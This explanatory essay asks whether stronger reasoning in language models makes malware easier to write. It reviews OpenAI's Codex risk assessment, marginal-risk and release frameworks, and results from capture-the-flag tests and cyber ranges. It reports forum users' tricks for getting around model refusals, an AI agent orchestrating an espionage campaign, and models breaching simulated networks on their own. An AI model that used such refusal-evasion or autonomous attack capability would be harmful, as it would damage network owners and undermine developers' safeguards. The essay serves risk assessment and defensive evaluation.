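# Does better machine reasoning make malware easier to write, and how do AI developers decide what to release?

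## Malware, reasoning models and the claim that one makes the other easier

Malware, short for malicious software, is any program written to harm, spy on or extort the people whose computers it runs on. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or input that uses one to gain unauthorised access or control. If a mail program doesn't check attachments properly, that flaw is the vulnerability, a message that abuses it is the exploit, and a spying program that arrives this way is the malware. The glossary of Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC (2018), uses the words in much the same way, though it also counts weaknesses in a system or process as vulnerabilities. Plenty of malware needs no exploit, because a victim opens the wrong file or an attacker logs in with a stolen password.

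Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write software, and models that reason well over many steps write it better. Malware is software, so better machine reasoning would seem to lower the barrier to entry, meaning the skill, time and money a person needs to produce working malware. In 2021, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, judged that Codex, its code-writing model at the time, did not materially lower that barrier. Models have improved greatly since then, so the question is open again, and the answer affects what AI developers should publish.

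### Where malware fits in an attack

*Hacking with AI*, a report by Hamin and Scott (2024) for the Atlantic Council think tank, divides an attack into five phases. The attacker gathers information about the target, gains a first foothold, and then acquires wider privileges and moves to more valuable machines. The next phase, impact, is the act the attacker came for, such as encrypting files for ransom or copying them. The remaining phase, evasion, is hiding all this from monitoring software. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Google DeepMind's Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), uses an older scheme of seven stages, in which preparing the malicious program is one stage and delivering, installing and controlling it are others.

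Neither scheme has a stage for making money, which criminals also have to do. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how the trade has changed since the 2000s. Toolmakers found it more profitable to rent out a working service, with customer support, than to sell tools that buyers struggled to use. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and sell the access, while others rent out networks of hijacked computers. Hughes, Collier and Thomas argue that technical skill matters only marginally in this economy, and that much of the difficulty lies in dull work such as administration, customer management and turning the proceeds into usable cash.

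### What better reasoning adds

A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before. Early models asked for a program began writing it immediately. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In this training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores the results, and the training procedure makes the steps behind the successful attempts more likely. Programming suits this procedure well because a computer can run the finished code against tests.

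Better reasoning helps most on long tasks, because errors compound. If a program takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Real steps are not independent, but the pattern explains why earlier models could write a short function and still fail at a whole application. Planning requires choosing the parts of a program before writing any of them. Debugging requires working back from an error message to a cause that may be hundreds of lines away. When a programmer joins components, each must deliver its output in the form the next one expects, and one wrong assumption can stop the whole program. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes has a further advantage, because a wrong step no longer ends the attempt.

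In June 2023, Hamin and Scott gave people with varying technical experience a set of hacking exercises to solve with either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources. ChatGPT helped novices reach working code and commands faster, but it also made things up, and novices were poorly equipped to notice. Hamin and Scott found no evidence at that time that a model could carry out several phases of an attack without a person stepping in between them.

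AI agents have since taken over much of that in-between work. An agent is a model that runs tools and commands in a loop until a task is done. As Hughes and colleagues explain, developers train the model to issue commands, such as reading or writing a file, and ordinary software carries them out and returns the results. An agent's ability to keep working matters as much as its reasoning. Fouad Matin of OpenAI, in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), called models' ability to work for extended periods the "forcing function" behind the company's warning, though he added that any defended environment would catch such attacks fairly easily. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the attackers in an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 used about as many techniques as a medium-risk group would, but stood out because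 they had an AI agent orchestrate them.

### The claim, premise by premise

The argument that better reasoning leads to more harm from malware has four premises, and each has drawn an objection.

1. Working malware takes multi-step programming. Against this, an attacker may not need to program at all, since malware is on sale, for rent and free to copy.
2. Better reasoning supplies that programming. It could do so and still change little if code is not the bottleneck, and would-be criminals fail for want of access, infrastructure or a way to get paid.
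3. People who lacked the skill can use the model's instead. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards: they train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that detect misuse, monitor accounts and ban offenders.
4. Better defence does not offset the added attacks. But defenders have the models too, and can use them to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

Good evidence supports the first two objections, at least for ordinary cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues collected almost 98,000 AI-related threads posted on underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and later added a sample up to July 2026. Ready-made scripts still dominated. Coding assistants mostly saved time for people who could already program, and newcomers complained that they got nothing useful from them. Because anyone can join these forums, the study tells us little about closed groups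 or larger operations.

AI can also lower the barrier for novices who never use a model themselves, by helping the people who write the malware they buy. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) calls the likely result "capability packaging". It forecasts that most small criminals will not become advanced hackers but may use AI-enhanced services that adapt public exploits and guide them after a break-in. On that view, better reasoning reaches unskilled people through the market for ready-made malware, so the existence of that market is a weaker objection than it looks.

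Among those who can use a model directly, moderately resourced groups may gain the most. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the security firm CrowdStrike's assessment that they do. These groups know enough to check a model's output and lack only the staff to work at scale, whereas less skilled operators often miss its mistakes. This reason to expect smaller gains for novices will weaken if models learn to catch their own mistakes, which is what training in reasoning aims to achieve.

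Safeguards make misuse harder but don't prevent it. Hughes and colleagues report that by late 2024, forum users were frustrated because tricks for getting around refusals usually stopped working within a week or so. Many turned to models they could run on their own machines, though these were slower and generally much worse. Hamin and Scott point out that the code an attacker wants often closely resembles code with an innocent use, a difficulty that no amount of training removes.

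On defence, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. This is a gain for defenders, but a patch protects only those who install it, and the same report notes that the time available to fix a flaw after its disclosure has shrunk to days in some cases. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, and warns that replacing human labour with AI could produce far more attacks. Defence could therefore improve on average while hospitals or town councils with old software become worse off.

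### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than similar people do without it, though definitions vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. Only a comparison between people can test whether novices benefit. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so that a difference in results is due to the model and not to who chose to use it. RAND ran a trial of this kind with 157 people. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which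 makes attacks faster and more numerous. The claim that AI helps unskilled people write malware is about capability uplift, so evidence that experts work faster does not establish it.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools, services and information allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step framework for assessing it. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own uses, and the paper calls one open when its weights, the numbers set during training, are widely available. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then sets out the risk that exists without open models, and then describes the defences already in place. The remaining steps are to provide evidence of the added risk, estimate how easily defenders could respond to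 it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The measured effect of releasing a model depends on the baseline. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with existing tools and 50 succeed with a new model. The model adds 30 successful attackers, because 20 would have succeeded anyway. If a comparable model already on the market lets 45 succeed, releasing the new one adds only 5. If defenders use the new model to block 20 of the 50, the net increase over the original baseline of 20 is 10.

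The number of attackers can change as well. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate yearly harm from four quantities:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose the new model also attracts 500 newcomers, each making one attempt with the same 5% chance of success. The total rises to 75 successes and the margin to 55, even though the model is no more capable. The researchers applied this kind of calculation to nine attack scenarios and estimated that AI raised the risk in seven. All four quantities contributed to the increase, and the estimates showed no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones. Many of the inputs came from language models standing in for experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

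In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their own framework to automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They wrote that malware needs a separate analysis and criticised the practice of treating different cyber threats as one. Their judgment also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. It cannot simply be carried over to newer models, because developers told Michigan Public in *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) that AI models had gone from producing hallucinations to finding real security flaws within a few months. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, since it provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks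 or to measure what is lost by withholding it.

### What a developer can release or withhold

Developers rarely face a plain choice between publishing and keeping silent. They can release five different things, separately or together.

| What the developer releases | What outsiders gain | What control remains |
|---|---|---|
| The finding, such as a test result | Knowledge that something is possible | None over the news, which does not include the means |
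| The method for training or building the system | A recipe, for those with the staff and computing power to follow it | None after publication |
| The code that trains or runs the system | Working software they need not write themselves | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| The weights | The model itself, to run and modify privately | Almost none |
| Access through a website or programming interface | The model's answers, without a copy of it | Monitoring, refusals, bans and withdrawal |

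For each of these, the developer also decides who gets access, for what purposes and when. Restricted access limits release to approved users, such as vetted security teams, while a staged release gives more users access over time.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights after releasing them, that users can train the refusals out of the model, and that the developer does not see what people do with it on their own machines. Skill and hardware still limit who can run such a model. Kapoor and colleagues also caution against assuming that a hosted model is safe, because its safeguards can fail and because a request to look for vulnerabilities may come from an attacker or from someone whose job is to fix them.

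## OpenAI's 2021 assessment of Codex

OpenAI published its assessment of Codex in July 2021 in the paper that introduced the model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Codex was a GPT language model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. A related version powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The paper was the first prominent one on a code-writing model to assess malware, though it covers the subject in only a few paragraphs and part of an appendix. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development".

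OpenAI limited this conclusion to the models "at their current level of capability" and called for continued study because it expected more powerful models to bring further advances. In a footnote, it based the conclusion on Codex's limitations as a programmer and on a set of security experiments. It reported the experiments briefly and mostly without numbers, so much of the support for the conclusion comes from the limitations.

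### Where Codex failed as a programmer

Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, because solutions to existing problems were already in the training data. Each problem asked for one short function, and an answer counted only if it passed every test. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general model it is based on, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one working answer for about 70% of the problems.

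Someone still has to pick out the working answer. A version with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the tests to choose among its answers, but only 44.5% when they chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. A user who could check the results therefore got far more from the model than one who couldn't.

Codex performed badly on longer tasks. The researchers took 13 simple text operations, such as converting a phrase to lower case or deleting every third character, and asked Codex to perform several in a row. Each added operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, so five more would leave between 1/32 and 1/243 of the original rate. This is like getting each added step right 33% to 50% of the time, far below the 95% in the earlier 20-step example. Chen and colleagues remark that a human programmer who can combine two such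 operations should be able to combine any number. Codex also made mistakes in matching instructions to variables. When asked to change three of four numbers and multiply all four together, it left one of the three unchanged and returned the product of only two.

A year later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, published the fuller analysis that OpenAI had used to assess the risks. They gave Codex harder specifications and had experts interpret the output. Codex did well with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, even when the description was short. It solved none of the concurrency problems, in which parts of a program run at the same time and must not interfere with one another. It worked best when the whole job fitted into one function or module, and struggled to design programs that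 spanned several.

These are failures of multi-step reasoning, and writing any large program, malicious or not, would expose them. But Khlaaf and colleagues also found that Codex often succeeded at difficult tasks if they were common exercises, and that whether its answer was right could depend on a single word in the request. Its success depended heavily on what the training data contained. Chen and colleagues note that GitHub hosts some malicious programs, so Codex's trouble with unfamiliar problems is not strong evidence that it would struggle to write well-known kinds of malware.

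### The security experiments

OpenAI's researchers found that Codex was poor at producing complete malicious programs when asked, but could supply components for larger ones. Some of these components, such as file encryption, are routine parts of legitimate software. Chen and colleagues describe Codex's strength as boilerplate, code that takes an experienced engineer little thought but requires more than copying and pasting.

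Chen and colleagues also tested whether Codex could find vulnerabilities, and compared it with simple code scanners, which check a program against a list of known bad patterns. Codex never gave better or more efficient results than the scanners. It also had no advantage over ordinary language models at drafting deceptive emails. On this evidence, they judged that Codex was no more efficient or effective for attackers than conventional tools, with one possible exception discussed below. This is a claim about marginal risk, as introduced earlier.

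The comparison with scanners is the best feature of the assessment, and some later assessments have lacked one. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote both papers and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised Anthropic in April 2026 for announcing a model's security abilities without comparing it with existing automated tools or giving its rate of false alarms.

Finally, OpenAI's staff checked for criminal interest by consulting professional threat analysts and monitoring online forums. They saw enthusiasm for training models on code but no mention of using language models to write malware. This is weak evidence of what criminals could have done with Codex, since few outsiders had been able to try it. The enthusiasm centred on freely available models, which OpenAI did not control.

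Chen and colleagues did not measure how much Codex helped people write malware, or define how large an effect would count as "material". Their results are consistent with their conclusion, but they would also be consistent with Codex helping a moderately skilled person assemble malware somewhat faster.

### How the hazard risk index works

Khlaaf and colleagues borrowed a method from safety engineering. An analyst gives each hazard a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Together they form the hazard risk index, which determines who, if anyone, may accept the risk.

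| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| 2: critical | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| 3: major | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
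| 4: minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

One of the paper's sample entries covers the risk that someone gives Codex a high-level description of a safety-critical system, such as an aerospace or weapons system, and it successfully writes part of the software. The paper rates the severity 1 because people could die, and the probability E on the grounds that Codex cannot write code beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. The combined index of 1E is acceptable after management review.

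Khlaaf and colleagues then list two controls: rate limits and a restriction on generating helper functions, the small routines that larger programs rely on. These controls change the index from 1E to 3E. This is slightly odd, because a rate limit should reduce how often misuse happens rather than how severe it is. But the probability was already at the bottom of the scale, so any improvement had to appear in the severity. The change doesn't affect the decision, since 1E and 3E fall in the same class.

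The letter matters much more. If a better model raised the probability from "improbable" to "remote" and the severity stayed the same, the uncontrolled hazard would become 1D, and senior managers would have to decide whether to accept it. If the probability rose one more step, the hazard would become 1C, and the rule would be to stop operations and fix the problem immediately.

None of the sample entries covers deliberate malware, so there is no published index to compare with the 2021 verdict. The framework does count property damage and the denial of important services as direct harm, which it ranks as catastrophic. Ransomware that closed a hospital would presumably score 1, and whether that risk was acceptable would again depend on the letter.

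Khlaaf and colleagues based the letters on the US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), in which "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. They had no data to support such a figure for Codex, and acknowledged that numbers were not always available for such a new technology. The "E" was an expert judgment based on the capability tests. According to the standard, severity and probability are not enough for assessing software, because engineers cannot work out a program's failure rate from historical data. Malware adds a further difficulty, because attackers deliberately look for the cases in which a model does what they want.

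### Controls and the release

Chen and colleagues recommended reviewing users, restricting how they use the model, monitoring them for abuse and limiting the rate of their requests when customers reach a model through OpenAI's own servers. Khlaaf and colleagues treated rate limits as a primary tool until a developer is confident that it has dealt with the other hazards. They suggested recording normal levels of use so that unusual volumes would stand out, and building classifiers to block malicious requests. They also wanted developers to repeat the capability tests throughout a product's life. They wrote that it was still an open question how far any of these measures would lower the risk index.

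Chen and colleagues thought rate limits and monitoring could manage the threat in the near term, but warned that their effectiveness "may scale sublinearly as more capable models are developed", meaning that protection may grow more slowly than the models' abilities. For example, if a user may send 100 requests a day and needs 20 attempts to get one usable component, the limit allows five components a day. If a better model needs only two attempts, the same limit allows 50.

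OpenAI followed much of this advice. In August 2021, it opened Codex to outside developers in a private beta and promised to review applications and expand access gradually (OpenAI, 2021). It considered whether each applicant's proposed use fell within its guidelines and whether the applicant was likely to explore the model safely. By March 2022, the company had ended the waiting list for its programming interface because it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, according to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022).

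OpenAI first designed its misuse detection with risks such as Codex-written malware in mind. The misuse its staff encountered included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. This is only mildly reassuring about malware, because requests for malicious code are hard to tell from innocent ones.

### A verdict that expires

OpenAI's main argument in 2021 was that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, because working malware needs long, connected programs and Codex could not write them. This argument holds only as long as models have that limitation. A model that can keep track of ten variables and design a program in several modules needs a new assessment, even if nothing else has changed. The comparison with conventional tools also stops applying once a model outperforms them.

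The argument also had a gap. A person can divide a large program into small pieces and ask for them one at a time, so that the model never faces the long chain on which it fails. OpenAI's own launch announcement emphasized this approach. It described programming as breaking a problem into simpler ones and then matching those to existing code, and called the matching "the highest barrier to entry" and the part at which Codex "excels most". The argument and the announcement, made a month apart, are compatible only if the main barrier to writing malware was planning and assembly, where Codex was weak. That may well have been true for complete novices, but it is less convincing for people who could already program a little.

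Chen and colleagues knew their verdict was temporary, and Khlaaf and colleagues' call for continuous evaluation is a sensible response. Neither paper named a test result that would trigger stronger controls. OpenAI later adopted capability thresholds that set such triggers in advance. A model meets the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

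In November 2025, OpenAI placed a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below that threshold but said it expected models to cross it in the near future. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first model that the company would treat as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but said that, given the model's test results, it "cannot rule out the possibility".

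In 2021 OpenAI was reassured because Codex had not demonstrated dangerous abilities, but in 2026 it was cautious because such abilities had not been ruled out. The models' weaknesses had also changed. The original Codex had made mistakes when given a fourth variable, while *Model Evaluation*, by the security firm Irregular, found GPT-5.3-Codex strong on well-defined reasoning tasks but weak at planning over long operations. The High rating does not directly overturn the 2021 conclusion about malware, because it concerns the scale of attacks more than the skill they require.

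### Which forecasts came true

In 2021, Chen and colleagues made a possible exception for polymorphic malware, which changes its code while continuing to do the same job. Many antivirus programs detect malware by checking for the fingerprints of known samples. A language model can write the same program in many different ways, so a more capable one might help attackers produce versions that match no known fingerprint. By May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that AI coding had accelerated the development of polymorphic malware, as Chen and colleagues had suggested it might. But polymorphism helps people who already have malware avoid detection, so this is only indirect evidence about whether AI helps novices write malware.

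Chen and colleagues also predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding flaws that scanners miss because recognizing them requires knowing what a program is supposed to do. For example, a website might not check whether a customer is allowed to open an account page. This prediction has also come true. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview can find complex vulnerabilities. Criminals have made similar use of AI, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*. The article describes a previously unknown flaw in a program's logic, of a kind that traditional tools might overlook.

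The silence on the forums did not last either. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who, by the end of 2025, had become more productive at developing malware with AI.

The warning that controls would lag behind ability is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) reports that for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI combined safety training, automated monitoring, enforcement based on threat intelligence, and a trusted-access scheme for the most advanced capabilities. Chen and colleagues had expected rate limits and abuse monitoring to suffice in the near term. The larger set of controls suggests that OpenAI no longer considered those two measures adequate, but it does not show whether controls have kept up with the models' abilities.

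## Tests of whether better reasoning brings better hacking

OpenAI's 2021 assessment of Codex depended on the model's trouble with long chains of steps. Since late 2024, developers have trained models specifically to work through such chains, and the models have become far better at mathematics and programming. They may not be as good at attacking computers, which also takes specialist knowledge and skill with security tools. Researchers have directly tested whether better reasoning improves hacking, mostly in two ways.

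In a capture-the-flag challenge, solving a security problem reveals a hidden string, the flag, which proves success. The model receives a short description, either a few files or the address of a practice machine, and a computer with the usual security tools. Scoring is automatic, so researchers can use dozens of challenges. But each one tests a narrow skill, such as breaking a weak cipher or working out what a compiled program does, and the format implies that a solution exists. Liu, Yu and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) that this "presumption of guilt" can make models look more capable than they would be against real systems, many of which have no usable flaw.

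The other kind of test is a simulated company network, or cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds ranges in which an attacker starts with some access to the network and must exploit a series of vulnerabilities in order. This tests planning over dozens of steps. A range can take months to build, so a result may rest on ten attempts at a single network. Until spring 2026, the institute's ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

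### Shanghai AI Laboratory's comparisons

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models. The researchers ran three of them both with and without step-by-step thinking. The capture-the-flag test was CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Each model had one run at each task and could submit up to three answers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came first, solving 10 tasks (25%). OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet solved nine each, although Claude 4 Sonnet ran with thinking switched off.

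Five pairs of results allow a closer comparison. Three compare the same model with thinking off and on, and two compare a standard model with a closely related one that had extra training in reasoning. The second test in the table, PACEbench, consists of simulated attacks.

| Pair | CyBench, without reasoning | CyBench, with reasoning | PACEbench, without reasoning | PACEbench, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
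| Qwen-3-8B, thinking off and on | 0% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-3-32B, thinking off and on | 5% | 17.5% | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 20% | 22.5% | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 2.5% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 25% | 6.7 | 13.3 |

On CyBench, reasoning helped in all five pairs, raising the total from 15 solved tasks to 32 out of a possible 200. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of all five improving would be about 1 in 32. The improvement didn't come from extra knowledge. With thinking on, Qwen-3-8B solved two challenges instead of none, even though it did slightly worse on three of four tests of security knowledge.

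The PACEbench results are less clear. The test had 15 scenarios built around publicly known vulnerabilities in real software: nine with a single target, three with several machines, two behind firewalls and one complete attack in which each break-in opened the way to the next. Models had five attempts at each. Three of the five pairs of reasoning and standard models tied, although Shanghai AI Lab concluded that reasoning models "consistently" posed a higher risk in these attacks. GPT-4o, a standard model, scored 16.7, ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

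No model completed the full attack. Qwen-3-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 broke into the first machine and then stalled because they lost track of the overall goal or failed to use what they had found. Models were also limited on CyBench, where most of the tasks they solved had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes. The exceptions had taken 42 and 132 minutes. Models gave the right answer on their first submission in 83 of the 90 successes, and seldom recovered from a wrong one.

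In a February 2026 update of the work, Liu and colleagues briefly summarize the capture-the-flag experiments. They report "a strong correlation between general reasoning capabilities and offensive success" and say the models consistently failed at tasks that need long planning or complex reverse engineering. The summary includes no correlation coefficient or new challenge scores, so this is hardly a second, independent finding.

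In newer tests, Liu and colleagues scored ten models from 0 to 1 on an enlarged PACEbench with 32 environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280 and Qwen3-max with 0.190. These scores are not comparable with those from 2025 because the tasks and their weights had changed. The four models that Liu and colleagues classed as reasoning models took the top four places, averaging 0.244 against 0.105 for the rest. But they classed Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 as standard models, although both reason before they answer. Counting those two as reasoning models narrows the gap, with averages of 0.191 for reasoning models and 0.114 for the rest.

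The models still did poorly on long attacks. None scored above 0.133 on the five chained attacks, and none finished the most complex one. The results for defended targets are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but their table gives three models a score of 0.333, which would mean each got past one. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score falls to about 0.27, but it stays in first place.

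### The AI Security Institute's series

Newer models soon passed that limit. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

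OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the first two is too small to rank them. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts by this account, and in three of ten according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

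The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck.

The December 2026 result is much harder to attribute to luck. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concerns a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps.

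| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computation. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. In 2025, models had seldom recovered from a wrong answer.

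The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off safeguards is reasonable in a test of what a model can do, but the head start is a flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, so the network was not trivially easy. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

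Other tests suggest that the models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not compromise fully hardened targets. Zero Energy followed many good security practices and was still compromised, so the significance of this limit depends heavily on what a tester means by "hardened".

### Time horizons

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and a test stops being informative once models solve everything in it. Time horizons are an attempt to get round this by measuring difficulty in human working time. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit. Researchers time experts on a set of tasks, or ask them for estimates, and then record how often a model succeeds at each. They fit a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

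odds of success = (H ÷ t)ᵏ

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If H is 3.2 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) on a task that takes an expert 48 minutes, and a 20% chance on one that takes 12.8 hours. A model with a horizon of several hours can therefore still be unreliable on a one-hour task.

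The firm Lyptus Research applied the method to offensive security with ten professionals. The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, gives horizons of 3.1 to 3.2 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

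The AI Security Institute uses a stricter standard, an 80% success rate, and allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On that basis, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

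To extrapolate, multiply the starting horizon by two for each doubling time that passes. GPT-5.3-Codex appeared in February 2026 with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Ten months later, in December 2026, the faster Lyptus trend gives

3.1 hours × 2^(10 ÷ 5.7) ≈ 10.5 hours

while the slower trend since 2019 gives about 6.3 hours. The calculation assumes that growth stays exponential at the measured rate and that future tests use the same token budget and similar tasks. It also assumes that GPT-5.3-Codex lies on the trend line, which it doesn't. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* notes that the two newest models in the study lie above both fitted lines. If they were unusually good for their date, 10.5 hours is too high, and if progress had just sped up, it is too low. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat the institute's trend as well, and the institute could not tell whether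 they were exceptions or the start of a faster one.

An older estimate shows how far off such a calculation can be. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025 and a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 18 minutes eight months later, in February 2026, but Lyptus measured one about ten times as long. The gap could reflect faster progress, different methods, or both. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) lists clear limitations of the first study, including that each model had only one attempt at each task.

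The most capable models are becoming difficult to measure. Only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a horizon.

### What causes the correlation

Models that reason better are generally better at hacking, but developers usually improve several things at once. A new model may also have more training on security tasks and better tools, and testers may let it compute for longer on each attempt. To learn which of these matters, researchers need to compare results where only one of them differs.

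Computation is the easiest factor to isolate because testers can give the same model a larger budget. The AI Security Institute found that models kept getting further through The Last Ones as the budget rose to 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit. More computation therefore improves hacking even when the model stays the same. But the newest models gain the most from it, which suggests that better reasoning is part of what makes the extra computation useful.

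Lyptus's results also suggest this, but less clearly. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens. This increase equals the ten months of progress in the extrapolation above. But they reran only the tasks that the model had failed. Some failures could become successes by luck on a second try, while the earlier successes were not retested, so some of the gain probably came from the extra attempt.

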